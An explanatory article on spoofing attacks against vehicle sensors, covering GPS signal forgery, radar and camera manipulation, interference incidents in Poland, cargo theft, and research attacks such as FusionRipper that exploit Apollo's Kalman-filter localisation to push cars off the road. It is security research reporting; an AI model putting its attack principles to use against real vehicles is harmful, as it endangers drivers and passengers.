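# Spoofing attacks on GPS, mmWave radar and cameras in vehicles

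## Sensors, false signals and the terms used to study them

Modern vehicles use electronic sensors to work out where they are and what is around them. A satellite receiver calculates the vehicle's position, radar measures the distance and speed of other objects, and cameras record the road and its signs, lights and markings. All three depend on radio waves or light from outside the vehicle. Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it processes as genuine. Security researchers have spoofed all three types of sensor, mostly under test conditions.

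In its voluntary guidance *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asks manufacturers to consider GPS spoofing, radar jamming and spoofing, and camera blinding, as well as the more familiar threat of altered software.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Several layers of software lie between a sensor reading and the car's movement. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and another car is stopped in its lane, 60 metres ahead.

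The radar sends out radio waves, picks up the echo and computes a distance of 60 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second. The camera takes a picture, and a neural network draws a rectangle around part of it and labels that part "car", with a confidence score. Other software aligns the two sensors in time and space and combines their results into one object, a stationary car 60 metres away. Perception is this step from sensor data to objects, signs, lights and lanes. It includes tracking, which follows each object from one moment to the next. If nobody brakes, the stopped car should be 58 metres away a tenth of a second later.

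Localisation runs alongside perception and estimates the vehicle's position and heading. The satellite receiver provides a global position, and motion sensors that measure acceleration and rotation are used to update the estimate between satellite readings. Many systems combine the two with a Kalman filter, which predicts a state and corrects it with measurements weighted by their uncertainty. By locating the vehicle on a detailed map, the software can determine whether the road ahead is straight, and so whether a stopped car is in the vehicle's path or in another lane around a bend.

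Prediction software estimates what nearby road users will do next, and planning software chooses a manoeuvre. To stop within 60 metres from 20 metres per second, the car must slow by 20² / (2 × 60), or about 3.3 metres per second every second. Leaving a gap of 5 metres raises this to about 3.6, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. Control software then turns the plan into brake and steering commands, and corrects them as the car slows.

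Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe the same sequence of modules in self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a label for structured surveys in computer security, including several in this field. Zhang and colleagues exclude newer systems that replace much of the sequence with a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving decisions, so their conclusions apply to the modular design.

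The chain works only if each module receives correct input. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, call this a trust assumption. Planning relies on perception and control relies on planning, so an error at the start can reach the brakes.

### What each sensor adds

Satellite positioning is the only one of the three that gives an absolute position. GPS, the American system, nominally has 21 satellites and 3 spares in orbit. Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou and Russia's GLONASS work alongside it. The general term for these systems is global navigation satellite system (GNSS).

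Radar in vehicles usually works at about 76 to 81 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 mm, and engineers call it mmWave radar for that reason. It measures distance, speed and direction, and it keeps working in fog and rain. Its weakness is coarse detail: as Khan and colleagues note, it separates objects by angle less finely than a camera or lidar does. (Lidar, which many driverless cars also carry, measures distance with laser pulses.)

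Cameras are cheap and record fine detail, and vehicles use them to read signs, traffic light colours and road markings. They perform poorly in low light. A single camera does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from the image.

The sensors' abilities overlap more for some tasks than for others, which affects how much damage one false reading can do. Radar and cameras can both detect a stopped car, so each can check the other. Radar does not register colour, so the vehicle usually has only its cameras to identify the colour of a traffic light.

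### Driver assistance and driverless cars

SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into six levels. The table's descriptions of these levels follow NHTSA and *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the AI components of automated vehicles.

| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person; the system warns or steps in for a moment | The person | Forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking |
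| 1 | The person, with help in either steering or speed | The person | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The person, with help in both | The person | Tesla Autopilot, Cadillac Super Cruise |
| 3 | The system, until it asks the person to take over | The system | Not widely available |
| 4 | The system, within a limited area or set of conditions | The system | Driverless taxis |
| 5 | The system, everywhere | The system | None available |

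At automation levels 0 to 2 the car assists a driver, and at levels 4 and 5 it needs no driver. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but NHTSA says that no vehicle on sale in the United States is fully automated.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, and lane centring need to know only what is near the car, which radar and cameras can detect. Cars with these features use satellite positioning mostly for navigation. A driverless car plans its path on a detailed map and has to know which lane it is in, and sometimes its position to within centimetres. A false satellite position may therefore matter a good deal to a driverless taxi even if it does not affect cruise control.

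Driverless cars have an advantage against spoofing because they usually carry more sensors and depend heavily on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. In cars with driver-assistance systems, the driver can override a wrong action, but only if they notice it in time.

### Spoofing and its neighbours

In computer security, spoofing has a broad meaning, which in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes any deliberate act that induces a user or resource to do the wrong thing. For satellite positioning, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines it more narrowly as the emission of GNSS-like signals that a civil receiver may acquire and track together with, or instead of, the intended ones.

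Jamming means overwhelming a sensor with noise so that it measures nothing useful. For satellite receivers, the FAA defines it as emissions that interfere with the receiver's ability to pick up the satellites' signals without mimicking them. CISA's *Improving the Operation and Development of Global Positioning System (GPS) Equipment* (2023), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, adds that jamming differs from accidental radio interference only in its intent. A receiver's loss of position is therefore not direct evidence of an attack.

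Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use standard security terms to distinguish jamming, which harms availability because the measurement is missing, from spoofing, which harms integrity because the measurement is present but wrong. Spoofing is often harder for a vehicle to handle. Software can respond to a missing position by relying on other sensors or slowing down, but a plausible false position gives it no obvious reason to do either. Spoofing can also harm availability. The FAA notes that it can leave a receiver unable to use GNSS at all, and that the effects can last after the false signal stops. The camera equivalent of jamming is blinding, in which strong light saturates the image sensor.

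A false signal can imitate what a sensor is designed to receive, as false GPS signals and radar echoes do, or it can exploit a response the designers did not intend, as infrared light shone at a camera does. Xiao and colleagues call such unintended responses "out-of-band", and their examples include microphones that pick up ultrasound. A camera that registers near infrared, the light just beyond the red end of human vision, also fits this description. An optical filter can block infrared light, but no frequency filter can remove a false GPS signal that has the same frequency as the real one.

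Stickers and patches on real objects are a separate matter. The camera correctly records a sticker on a stop sign, and the error arises later, when perception software interprets the picture. Gupta and Passerone (2026) collect many such cases in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. In one, a printed patch on a car's bonnet caused a common object detector, YOLOv3, to miss the car. In another, a pattern that looked like dirt on the road made a lane-centring system steer left.

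Of the attacks from 2017 to 2021 that Shen and colleagues collected, 63% changed physical objects, 28% acted on a sensor and 11% required access to the vehicle's software or its development. Some attacks fell into more than one group.

Researchers classify some attacks differently. Gupta and Passerone use the word spoofing for fake pedestrians or speed limits shown on an electronic display, while Shen and colleagues group digital billboards with altered objects. The second classification seems better, because anyone at the roadside can see the picture on the display and the camera records it accurately.

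Hacking means gaining access to the vehicle's computers. The first cybersecurity recall of cars, in 2015, affected 1.4 million vehicles in the United States after a breach that allowed remote control of the engine and steering, according to *Updated NHTSA Automotive Cybersecurity Best Practices*, a blog post by the software-security vendor Synopsys. Spoofing does not require access to the vehicle's computers. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that physical attacks act upstream of authentication and encryption, so encryption can end up protecting a measurement that was already false when it entered the car's network.

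### The threat model

The practical danger of a published attack depends on what the attacker needs to carry it out. Researchers set out these requirements in a threat model, a description of what they assume the attacker knows, owns and can do.

Xiao and colleagues found that most studies assume the attacker cannot touch the victim's sensor. The false signal therefore has to cross open air, and it weakens as it spreads. A result at close range with a sensor fixed to a bench is weak evidence about a car passing at speed, because the attacker would also have to keep the signal on a moving target.

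Line of sight matters because light, GPS signals and radar signals travel mostly in straight lines. The RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), which reprints part of an FAA guide for pilots, explains that aircraft suffer most from GNSS interference because a receiver high up is in view of many more transmitters. For a car on the ground, buildings, hills and other traffic block some signals. Radar and cameras also cover only a certain field of view.

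The third element is the attacker's knowledge, which is described in terms taken from machine learning research. NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's structure. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, but white-box tests are still useful because they show how a system and its defences perform in the worst case.

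Shen and colleagues classed two-thirds of the attacks they counted as white-box, 24% as grey-box and 9% as black-box. White-box research can still be realistic. Xiao and colleagues point out that most studies let the attacker examine an identical device beforehand or read its documentation. Carmakers sell the same model, with the same sensors, in large numbers, so an attacker who has never touched a particular car may still know its radar very well. The white-box assumption is harder to defend for software that a company keeps to itself, such as the perception network of a driverless taxi.

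The threat model also includes the attacker's equipment, which has become much cheaper for radio. A software-defined radio generates and processes signals in software, so researchers who once needed dedicated hardware for each radio system can now reuse one device by changing its program. This made radio security research affordable for small laboratories.

### Three kinds of error

Published attacks on these sensors produce errors of three kinds, and each enters the chain at a different point.

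- A wrong own position. False satellite signals shift the vehicle's localisation. In the example above, the radar would still measure 60 metres to the stopped car, but the software might place that car in the neighbouring lane.
- A wrong distance or speed of another object. False radar echoes can move an object closer or further away in the data, or add a phantom object, one that the sensor reports although nothing is there. The car may then brake too late, or brake for nothing.
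- A wrong reading of the scene. Light that people cannot see, or do not notice, can change the camera's picture so that perception software misses or misreads a sign, a traffic light or a lane line.

Zhang and colleagues stress that a false measurement matters only if it gets through sensor fusion and the later modules and changes what the vehicle does. Tracking software, for instance, can tolerate some missed detections.

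## How GPS receivers are misled, and what has happened on the road

A GPS receiver finds its position by measuring how long satellite signals take to reach it. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and continuously broadcasts its place in orbit and the time it sent the signal. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, so a signal from directly overhead takes roughly 67 milliseconds to reach the ground.

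A single distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. A second distance narrows the possible places to a circle, and a third to two points, only one of which lies near the Earth's surface. Three satellites would therefore be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. Phones and cars contain cheap quartz clocks, however, and light covers about 300 m in a microsecond, so a clock error of one microsecond makes every distance wrong by about 300 m. The receiver deals with this by treating its own clock error as a fourth unknown, next to its three coordinates, and it needs a fourth satellite to solve for it. The same equation holds for every satellite:

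measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

A GPS receiver calculates its clock error along with its position, as a simplified example on a straight line shows. Suppose a receiver is somewhere between two transmitters 600 km apart, and it measures 200.3 km to the first and 400.3 km to the second. The measurements add up to 600.6 km, which is 0.6 km too much. A fast clock lengthens both distances equally, so each is 0.3 km too long. The receiver is therefore 200 km from the first transmitter, and its clock is one microsecond fast. Two transmitters are enough here because there are two unknowns, one coordinate and the clock error. In three dimensions there are three coordinates and the clock error, so the receiver needs four satellites.

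This method removes an error that all the signals share, but not an error in only one of them. If the second signal bounces off a building and travels 300 m further, the measurements become 200.3 and 400.6 km. The receiver then attributes 0.45 km to clock error and places itself at 199.85 km, which is 150 m from its true position. It cannot detect the mistake, because two measurements always fit two unknowns exactly. Real receivers usually pick up more than four satellites, and the additional measurements can expose one that disagrees with the rest. But they cannot expose a complete set of false signals that agree with one another, because those signals fit a possible position, even though the receiver is somewhere else.

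Solving for the clock error also gives the receiver very accurate time. Many devices use GPS mainly for this, including tachographs, which log truck drivers' hours in Europe, so a false signal can disrupt them even when the position doesn't matter.

### Why a receiver accepts a false signal

GPS signals are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground. Johnston and Warner (2003), in *Think GPS Cargo Tracking = High Security*, put their strength at about 10⁻¹⁶ watts and compared it to seeing a 25-watt light bulb in Tokyo from Los Angeles. A nearby transmitter can overpower the signal from a satellite thousands of kilometres away, which makes GPS easy to jam and to imitate.

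The US government also publishes the specification for the civilian signal so that any manufacturer can build a receiver without asking permission, which is a large part of why phones now have one. The specification therefore describes the signal that a receiver will accept as coming from a satellite.

The ordinary civilian GPS signal carries no proof of origin. GPS satellites also send an encrypted signal, but the US military reserves it for its own use. Johnston and Warner stressed that the civilian signal was not designed for security. Europe's Galileo has since added a form of authentication to its civilian service, but it helps only receivers whose makers have built in the check.

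Each GPS satellite repeats its own distinctive code. A receiver searches the incoming radio noise for these codes, and once it finds one, it keeps following it with small corrections. An ordinary receiver has a single antenna that picks up signals from the whole sky and does not measure their direction. If it has just started up or has lost the genuine signals, it searches again and may settle on the strongest match, whatever the source. A false signal that closely resembles the genuine one can also take over without interrupting the receiver's tracking, which requires far more skill and leaves fewer traces.

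From that point on, the receiver works normally but on false inputs. The receivers that Johnston and Warner examined in 2003 even accepted signals far stronger than any satellite could produce, which a simple check would have caught.

### From the laboratory to a Tesla

Johnston and Warner used commercial test equipment to mislead GPS receivers of the kind that trucking companies used for cargo tracking. They knew of no criminal who had done the same, but thought it was only a matter of time.

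In 2008 Todd Humphreys and colleagues, in *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*, described a portable spoofer they had built for research at Cornell University. It could produce false signals synchronised with the genuine ones, and the researchers used it to study how receivers behave during a careful attack and to develop defences. Their work made the threat look more serious, because one small device could now do what test equipment did only crudely. The paper also documented the many difficulties an attacker would have to overcome.

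Humphreys later moved to the University of Texas at Austin, and in 2013 his team tested false GPS signals on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the agreement of those on board. The signals made the yacht appear to have drifted off course. When the crew corrected the supposed drift, they steered the yacht off its intended course, while the chart on the bridge showed it back on its line.

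*All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (Kexiong Zeng and colleagues, 2018) examined whether drivers would use clues from the road to notice that their navigation was wrong. Forty people in the United States and China drove in a simulator with turn-by-turn navigation that was fed false positions. 95% of them followed the directions to the wrong destination without noticing. The few who did notice had seen that the type of road around them did not match the one on the map. This is strong evidence that people trust navigation in unfamiliar places, but much weaker evidence about drivers who know the area. A simulator also has fewer signposts and landmarks than a city.

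In June 2019 Regulus Cyber, an Israeli firm that marketed protection against GPS spoofing, published the best-known spoofing test on a production car, a Tesla Model 3 running Navigate on Autopilot. This driver-assistance function follows a planned route along motorways and can take exits. Regulus reported that the car was still some miles from its exit when the false position made the exit seem close, and that the car then slowed, signalled and turned off at the wrong place. Tesla rejected the firm's safety claims as marketing. It accepted that spoofing can affect any product that uses public GPS signals, but argued that the effect on its cars was minor and that the driver remains responsible.

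Both sides can be largely right. The test showed that a car's route-following function could act on a false position, not just display it on a map. But Regulus transmitted from the test car, so the test is weak evidence of what a roadside attacker could do, and the driver could override the car throughout.

### Disturbed navigation in Poland

Drivers around Gdańsk, on Poland's Baltic coast, have had to deal with frequent GPS interference. GPS World's *Polish institute analysis finds drastic increase in GNSS interference, offers guidelines* (2026) reports figures from a monitoring station that Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications runs in the city. In May and June 2026, the station recorded disruption lasting several hours, in all satellite navigation bands, on 70% of days. Only 10% of days in May and 13% in June were free of interference. In the first 19 days of August, full disruption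 occurred on 63% of days.

These percentages count days with any disruption, so they overstate how often a given journey would be affected. Galka Reczko (2026), in *Phones, drones and ships running blind as GPS malfunctions across Poland*, also reports that stations belonging to the company Blue Dot Solutions recorded almost 90 hours of disruption in the region in July, which is about 12% of the month, or up to 20% with a different method of counting. *GNSS Interference in the Baltic Sea*, an earlier study by GPSPATRON, which makes monitoring equipment, and Gdynia Maritime University, found 84 hours in six months at ground level in neighbouring Gdynia. The stations and methods differ, so the two figures do not give an exact growth rate, but they are consistent with the institute's account of a sharp deterioration in 2026.

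What the drivers saw varied. In September 2026 a journalist described his own trip from the Kashubia region to Warsaw in Auto Świat's *Problemy z GPS w Polsce narastają. Eksperci nie mają dobrych wiadomości*. The map on his car's screen put him beside the road at some moments and in the middle of a field at others, and at one point he was unsure which way to turn. He assumed that his phone had broken. gov.pl's *When GPS lies* (2026), an explainer on the Polish government's website, lists further effects on road users:

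- When the time in their tachographs no longer matched, some trucks could not continue, and workshops in northern Poland reported more business after nights of interference.
- Car-sharing apps showed cars in the middle of Puck Bay or on Russian territory in 2025. Customers could not unlock a car standing in front of them, or could not end the rental.
- Rental scooters slowed down or braked abruptly because their position appeared to fall inside a restricted zone.

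### Jamming or spoofing, and by whom

Most of the measurements near the ground point to jamming. GPSPATRON attributed the majority of the 84 hours of interference it measured to jamming. The institute expects the trouble to continue as long as military activity in the Baltic region requires jamming signals. Its statistics count disturbed frequency bands and do not separate false signals from noise.

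Spoofing has nevertheless grown. Between June and October 2025 a ship carried GPSPATRON's sensor out of the Port of Gdańsk, and GPSPATRON's *New GNSS Interference Report Released* describes a change from plain jamming to a combination of spoofing and jamming. According to GPS World's *New GNSS interference report released*, the interference was weak or barely detectable in the port and much stronger offshore. Measurements at sea are therefore a poor guide to what a car in the city receives. According to gov.pl, falsified signals are also becoming more common, as opposed to a complete loss of signal.

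The symptoms give some indication, though not a firm one, of whether a receiver is being jammed or fed false signals. A jammed receiver typically loses its position or reports a poor one that wanders, as the Auto Świat journalist's marker did. False signals better explain cars that appear steadily on Russian territory. Nobody appears to have recorded the radio signals at those cars, so this explanation remains an inference.

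The institute called the interference deliberate, external and connected with electronic warfare. Its August analysis did not name a source, according to European Spaceflight's *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast* (2026). Poland's Civil Aviation Authority stated in July 2025 that evidence before the International Civil Aviation Organization traced interference over the Baltic to Russian territory, and that organisation's council called on Russia to stop. Galka Reczko cites Polish experts who place the main sources of both spoofing and jamming in Kaliningrad, the Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. Russia has described its measures as a defence against Ukrainian drones.

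Lithuania reported in 2026 that the number of spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad had grown from a few to several dozen, with a reach of up to 450 km. That distance is close to the radio horizon of an airliner at cruising altitude, so it should not be taken as the range for spoofing a car.

Jamming on the road can also start inside a vehicle. *Zakłócanie GNSS* (2025), a presentation by the Polish aviation authority Urząd Lotnictwa Cywilnego, describes a man from La Rochelle, France, who had to pay a €2,000 fine in 2017 after he "forgot" to switch off a GPS jammer in his vehicle.

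### Cargo theft in the United States

Reports of GPS spoofing on American roads mostly concern stolen freight, where "spoofing" can mean several different things. The most famous case is the theft of two truckloads of Santo Tequila, worth more than $1 million, in November 2024. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US government lab that has developed a spoofing detector for trucks, cites it as a case in which thieves spoofed GPS, but notes that the case was not part of its own research.

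CBS News' *Two truckloads of Guy Fieri's tequila vanished last year* describes how criminals set up fake trucking companies online, won the job through an intermediary and hired drivers who knew nothing of the scheme. The drivers collected the tequila in Laredo, Texas, and took it to Los Angeles as instructed. Meanwhile, the logistics company received false breakdown messages, a video of a stranded truck and tracking data that put the load near Washington, D.C., on its way to Pennsylvania. Keith Lewis, who investigated the theft for the cargo-crime firm Verisk CargoNet, concluded that the thieves had organised it entirely online and might never have been in the country.

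The gang controlled the data that the logistics company saw, so it did not need to send a false satellite signal to a truck in Texas, which it could not have done from abroad. IMPO's *Thieves make off with $1 million in Sammy Hagar, Guy Fieri's tequila* likewise reports an allegation that software had generated the false tracking. No public account of the case establishes that there was a false radio signal, and the receiver was not spoofed in the sense used for sensors.

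This looser use of the word is normal in the freight business. Amazon Relay's *Geospoofing*, a page for the trucking companies that carry Amazon's goods, uses "GPS spoofing" for any manipulation of location data that hides a theft. *Carriers spoof location to mitigate costs, improve metrics*, an article in the trade magazine CCJ, describes drivers and companies that falsify a phone's location, many of whom are not thieves. Some want to look punctual, and others want to hide that they have put the load on a train, which is slower and cheaper. Chain, a company that tracks more than a million loads a year, told the magazine that fraudulent tracking on its platform had risen by 300% in two years. That figure measures falsified tracking data, so it doesn't show how often anyone transmits a false signal.

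Cargo theft is increasing. The FBI's April public warning, *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026), estimates losses in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million in 2025, 60% more than the year before. The average theft was worth $273,990. The FBI says the thieves use fraudulent emails to take over the accounts of brokers and trucking companies, bid for real loads in the victims' names and change the destination. The warning does not mention GPS.

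In October 2026 a new series of thefts put spoofing back in the news. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) relays an Ars Technica summary of an NBC News investigation, which reported that thieves had taken more than $100 million of data centre equipment since June. Their method closely matches the one the FBI described. The only detail about location is that somebody falsified the tracking coordinates in one of the largest thefts to defeat digital monitoring. The summary does not specify whether this was done by radio or in software, so the headline's claim that thieves are spoofing GPS goes well beyond the evidence.

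Jamming's role in cargo theft is better documented than spoofing's, at least in Mexico, where the government estimated in 2020 that interference devices had aided 85% of thefts. A jammer stops a truck's tracker from reporting its location, so the owner knows something is wrong but not where to look. RNTF knows of no comparable statistics for the United States, which has no wide-area detection system. In one survey, 71% of shipping professionals ranked GPS jamming and spoofing among their top concerns, but the survey did not count incidents. ORNL states that international criminal networks do use spoofing to steal trucks, though its lead researcher on the subject, Austin Albright, is still planning research to measure how common this is. Radio spoofing of trucks is plausible and the equipment exists, but nobody has yet shown how often it happens.

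### A wrong map and a wrong turn of the wheel

When false signals reach only a navigation display, the harm depends on how the driver responds. The driver may take the wrong road, arrive late, end up somewhere dangerous or be distracted trying to make sense of the screen. gov.pl's guide *Nie ufaj ślepo mapie. Czego uczą nas zakłócenia GPS* (the title begins "Don't trust the map blindly") identifies the main difficulty as the lack of a clear warning, since the map keeps giving directions after its data have become unreliable. The driver still steers by sight, so a false position on the display does not by itself take the car off the road.

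Some vehicles act on a false position without asking anyone. In a minor example, software slowed rental scooters in Poland when their riders could see no reason for it. Regulus described something similar in the Tesla, where a false position triggered a manoeuvre meant for another stretch of road. In both cases the software used the position to make a coarse judgement, such as whether the vehicle was inside a zone or near an exit, and a person was there to respond.

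A driverless car can need far more precision than that, because an American motorway lane is about 3.7 m wide and a car about 1.9 m, which leaves about 0.9 m on either side. A GPS signal covers that distance in three billionths of a second. An error too small to notice on a navigation screen could therefore put the car across a lane line, with nobody at the wheel to correct it.

Such a car is harder to mislead than a phone. Johnston and Warner gave the average error of ordinary GPS as about 18 feet (5.5 m), which is wider than the lane, so no sensible design steers by GPS alone. With sensor fusion, a false position affects the steering only if the software gives it enough weight against the other sensors. The research attack FusionRipper was designed to test this weakness.

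## False GPS in vehicles that combine several positioning sensors

No single sensor gives a driverless car the centimetre accuracy it needs on every road. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes how Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, solves this by combining GPS, motion sensors and laser scans. Each fails in conditions that the others can usually handle.

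Much of the error in an ordinary satellite position comes from inaccuracies in the satellites' orbits and clocks and from delays in the atmosphere. A nearby reference station at a precisely surveyed point has almost the same errors, so a car can use the station's data to remove them. This technique, real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), reduces the error to centimetres in open country and works in almost any weather. It is much less accurate near tall buildings and trees, which block or reflect the signals.

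The motion sensors take about 200 measurements a second, and software adds these up to work out how far the car has moved. The sensors need no outside signal, so false GPS cannot affect their measurements, although researchers have disturbed such sensors with sound at close range. Small errors also add up, so a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration puts the calculated position off by 0.5 m after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute.

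For laser positioning, the company first drives the roads and records a map of the height of each small patch of ground and how strongly it reflects laser light. The car's lidar then scans the same road, and software finds the best match on the map. This works well in streets full of distinctive features, but bad weather interferes with it, as do roadworks that make the map out of date. On a route with a newly paved stretch, a version that used only reflected light misplaced the car by up to 12 m. Adding the height data and better weighting cut the largest error to 32 cm.

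Wan and colleagues tested the combined system on about 60 km of real roads. On 48 km of ordinary roads, its typical error was 5.4 cm with GPS and 7.5 cm without it. On 10 km of roads with poor satellite reception, GPS made almost no difference (7.3 cm with it and 7.0 cm without). GPS therefore adds little accuracy while the laser matching works. It matters most when the matching fails, so removing it to prevent spoofing would eliminate the main fallback.

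### How the filter weighs its readings

Software has to combine these readings, which arrive at different rates and always differ slightly, into one position. Apollo and most comparable systems use a Kalman filter for this. Of 18 papers on fused positioning at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, 14 used one.

A Kalman filter continually updates an estimate and its variance, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. Apollo's filter tracks position, speed, orientation and the motion sensors' errors together, so its equations use matrices. The principle is easier to see with a single number, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

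In the **predict** step, the filter moves the old estimate x by the movement u that the motion sensors measured. It also increases the variance P by a fixed amount Q, because every calculated movement adds some error:

predicted x = x + u

predicted P = P + Q

In the **update** step, a reading z arrives from GPS or from the laser matching, with its own variance R. The filter calculates a weight K between 0 and 1, called the Kalman gain, and moves the estimate that share of the way towards the reading:

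K = predicted P / (predicted P + R)

new x = predicted x + K × (z − predicted x)

new P = (1 − K) × predicted P

If the prediction is poor and the reading is good, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading. In the opposite case, K is close to 0 and the estimate hardly moves.

Before the update, an outlier test checks whether the reading is plausible at all. The common choice is a chi-squared test, which compares the squared distance between reading and prediction with the variance that one would expect for that distance:

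score = (z − predicted x)² / (predicted P + R)

If the score is above a threshold, usually 3.841, the filter discards the reading or uses only part of it. If the variances are correct and the errors are normally distributed, a genuine reading scores above 3.841 only 5% of the time.

Suppose the predicted variance and the GPS variance are both 0.04 square metres, a typical error of 20 cm each. K is 0.04 / 0.08, or 0.5. A GPS reading 0.3 m from the prediction has a score of 0.09 / 0.08, or about 1.1, so the filter accepts it and moves the estimate halfway towards it, by 0.15 m. The variance of the estimate falls to 0.02 square metres. A reading 1 m away, perhaps from a signal that bounced off a building, has a score of 1 / 0.08, or 12.5, so the filter rejects it and leaves the estimate unchanged.

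If the accepted GPS reading was wrong, the laser readings that follow reduce the error. Suppose the car was exactly where the filter had predicted, and the laser matching puts it there with a variance of 0.01. The first laser reading reduces the error from 0.15 m to 0.05 m. In the Apollo version that researchers later attacked, about five laser readings arrived for every GPS reading. After five, the error would be 1 to 2 cm, ignoring the small variance that the car's movement adds between readings.

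The size of the variance also determines how easily the filter accepts a reading. When a car comes out of a long tunnel, its predicted variance may have grown to 0.16. With the same GPS variance as before, K is 0.8, so a reading 0.3 m away now moves the estimate by 0.24 m. The test also accepts readings up to 0.88 m away, compared with 0.55 m before. This is sensible because a car that has gone without good readings for a while needs a large correction. Researchers say that a filter in this state has low confidence, meaning only that its calculated variance is large.

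### The take-over effect

Many engineers expected fusion to defeat GPS spoofing, because a false GPS reading has to pass the outlier test and is then weighed against the laser readings. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) tested that expectation on Apollo's positioning filter. The researchers chose Apollo because Baidu used it in a taxi service and had published the filter, though only as a compiled program, without its source code.

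One study of Apollo examined sideways errors in the position estimate, which can take a car out of its lane. Apollo's control software uses the filter's estimate to steer towards the centre of the lane. If the estimate drifts to the right, the software steers left, and the real car moves left by about the same distance. Apollo's perception software could not be relied on to prevent this, because its task was to detect obstacles, and the system left it to localisation to detect that the car was leaving the road. The researchers calculated that the estimate had to be wrong by about 0.9 m for a car to leave a local road and by about 2.4 m for it to reach the opposite lane.

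Using a four-minute recording of a real drive in Sunnyvale, California, the researchers first searched by computer for the false GPS positions that would move the estimated position furthest in each short stretch. A real attacker could not run this search, because it requires the filter's output after every attempt. Even so, 71% of these worst cases moved the estimated position by less than 50 cm, and 76% moved it by less than the 0.9 m needed to leave a local road. On artificial data with no sensor noise, the largest error in any stretch was 7.6 cm. Fusion therefore protects a car most of the time, but ordinary sensor noise weakens that protection.

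In 14% of the stretches, however, the error exceeded 2 m. The estimate moved further with each false reading, and after a while the filter began to reject the laser readings, which were correct. Shen, Won and colleagues called this the take-over effect. It happens because the outlier test can only compare a reading with the filter's own estimate. Once false GPS has moved that estimate far enough, the filter discards correct laser readings as outliers, so they can no longer correct the error.

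The take-over effect was associated with a large variance in the filter at the start of the stretch and a large variance reported by the laser matching. Both make the filter give GPS more weight. The association was strong in one statistical test and moderate in the other, but the data came from a single short drive. The researchers traced both conditions to ordinary sensor noise and imperfect matching, which engineers can reduce but not eliminate. An attacker cannot see the variances from outside the car or control them, so an attack can only exploit moments of low confidence when they happen to occur.

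### FusionRipper on recorded drives

Shen, Won and colleagues built an attack on this principle, called FusionRipper, and tested it on six recorded drives, one from Baidu and five from a public dataset of Korean roads. In each attempt, they applied false positions for up to two minutes from a starting point in the recording. On every recording, at least 97% of attempts moved the position estimate far enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% moved it far enough to put the car on the wrong side of the road.

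In a control experiment on the Baidu recording, false positions chosen at random succeeded in only 3.7% of attempts to send the vehicle off the road and 0.2% of attempts to send it onto the wrong side, while FusionRipper succeeded in 98% and 97%. Its high success rates therefore come from the way it exploits the filter's periods of low confidence.

The Korean data had no map for the laser matching, so the researchers substituted perfect laser positions with a typical variance. They also picked the recordings on which the filter had the lowest variance. Both choices should make the attack harder, so poor laser data probably did not inflate these five results. The perfect positions also make the results less realistic, because laser matching makes mistakes on a real road.

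The headline percentages are also best cases because the researchers tried many settings on each recording and reported the most successful, which differed between recordings. A real attacker would have to choose the settings beforehand. When the researchers chose them using four of the Korean recordings and applied them to the fifth, the average success rate was 84.2% for making the vehicle leave the road and 80.7% for moving it onto the wrong side of it. These figures better indicate how well the method would work on a new road, though the same vehicle recorded all five drives.

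In an article from the researchers' university (UC Irvine, 2020), a team member said that an attacker who followed a car for two minutes would have a 97% chance of success. The experiments don't support that figure for real traffic, where the attacker would also have to get a false signal into the receiver and keep it there. Qi Alfred Chen, who led the team, made the more defensible point in the same article that sensor fusion "is not a panacea for self-driving car security". The team also alerted 29 companies that were developing or testing driverless cars.

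### The Ghost Navigator and the car's movement

The study that introduced FusionRipper found no significant link between motion sensor readings and the take-over effect. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) disputed this. The filter uses acceleration and rotation in its predict step, so they affect the predicted variance and therefore the weight the filter gives to GPS. To separate this effect from sensor noise, the team generated noise-free data for different kinds of driving and fed it into their own filter. The same false position moved the filter's estimate by different amounts depending on how the simulated car was moving.

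They then checked the model against Apollo, using recordings of a real vehicle. Their filter predicted the error in Apollo's position to within 1.33% on average. That is good agreement, but the vehicle drove in a straight line at no more than 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h), so the test gives little evidence about faster driving or bends.

An attack that took the car's movement into account did better than FusionRipper in a direct comparison on one of Baidu's recorded datasets:

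| Intended error | *The Ghost Navigator* | FusionRipper in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Car leaves the road | 82% | 59.5% |
| Car reaches the wrong side | 73.5% | 45.5% |

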